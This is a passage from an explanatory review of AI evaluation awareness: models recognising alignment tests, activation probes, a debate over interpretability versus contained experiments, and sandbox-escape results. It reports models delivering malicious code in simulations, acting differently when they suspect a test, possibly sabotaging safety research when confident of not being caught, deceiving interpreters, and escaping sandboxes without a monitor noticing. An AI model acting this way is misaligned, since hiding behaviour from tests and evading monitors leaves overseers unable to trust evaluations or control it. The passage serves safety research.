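It is unclear how close real models come to this. In a set of 100 simulated hacking scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did so in 0.3% and 0%. But the later models also considered much more often that they might be in an alignment test, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. The researchers therefore could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and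 how much from better recognition of tests.

Other experiments give conflicting results on whether a model's reasoning about being tested changes its behaviour. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Schoen and colleagues in which removing this reasoning could increase a model's covert misbehaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that when reasoning models say they are being tested, it has little effect on what they do. A test can also overstate misbehaviour, because a model may attack targets it believes are simulated when it would leave real people alone.

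Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, adds that failures of training and of testing may occur together. If training produces a misaligned model, assessments of that model are likely to be less reliable than they would otherwise seem.

Testers can make their simulations more realistic. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built a detailed imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. On ordinary programming tasks, most models did worse than chance at telling the imitation from real use, and the best was right 62% of the time. But models could still identify a scenario as a test when it gave them a chance to sabotage safety research, often because the stakes were unusually high. Developers probably don't yet give models such work, so the task itself is good evidence of a test.

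If a model suspects it is being tested as often in real use as in tests, that suspicion does less to weaken inferences from the tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the model Beam mentioned being tested at similar rates in safety tests and real traffic, except in jailbreak tests. However, this comparison counts only suspicions that the model writes down. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) notes that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

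### Activations recorded during tests

Looking inside the network avoids this problem only if researchers work from the weights, which are the same in a test and in use. Most interpretability research on language models also relies on activations, which can differ between testing and use. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), simple probes could distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts using activations in each of the six models examined, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer.

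If researchers record activations only on prompts that the model classifies as tests, the signal that marks a test will barely vary in their data. A simplified model built from that data may therefore omit the signal, much as Friedman and colleagues' compressed bracket models omitted information needed for new patterns. Ablation can similarly miss a component that acts only when the model classifies a prompt as not a test. Disabling that component on prompts classified as tests will change nothing, and researchers may conclude that it is unimportant.

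Access to activations also offers a partial remedy. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. By adjusting its activations, they made it behave during a test as it did with real users. A little knowledge of the mechanism made the run more informative but didn't replace it. Hua and colleagues had trained the difference into the model, though, so they knew what to expect if the adjustment worked. With an ordinary model, researchers can't easily tell whether an adjustment has revealed its normal behaviour or produced behaviour that would never occur in use.

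### Safer experiments or better explanations

Park defended his preference for safer experiments in replies under *The limited upside of interpretability*. He argued that running a system is an efficient way to get useful information, and that people can understand precautions such as disconnecting it from outside networks. He was more worried that an AI would learn how researchers planned to read its internals and deceive them. He said he would be much more optimistic about interpretability if researchers could keep those plans off the internet and out of the AI's training data.

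Beren replied that running the system is more dangerous because it can then act on the world, whereas researchers can study its weights before running it. He accepted that some runs would be necessary and wanted researchers to use interpretability tools during them, for example to detect whether the AI had realised it was in a simulation.

AISI's recent results give some reason to doubt that containment will stay easy. The institute tested whether models could escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempted escapes succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技. The model had its safeguards switched off, and the figure excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated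 actions, so Park's precautions still have value.

Jenner argues that no safe experiment can settle some questions, such as whether a system would betray its developers given a real chance. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested, but they acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it is highly confident of not being caught. Repeating the same tests would not rule this out. A forecast from the model's internals would be worth making here even if it took a lot of work and was not very reliable, but researchers have not yet shown that they can make one.
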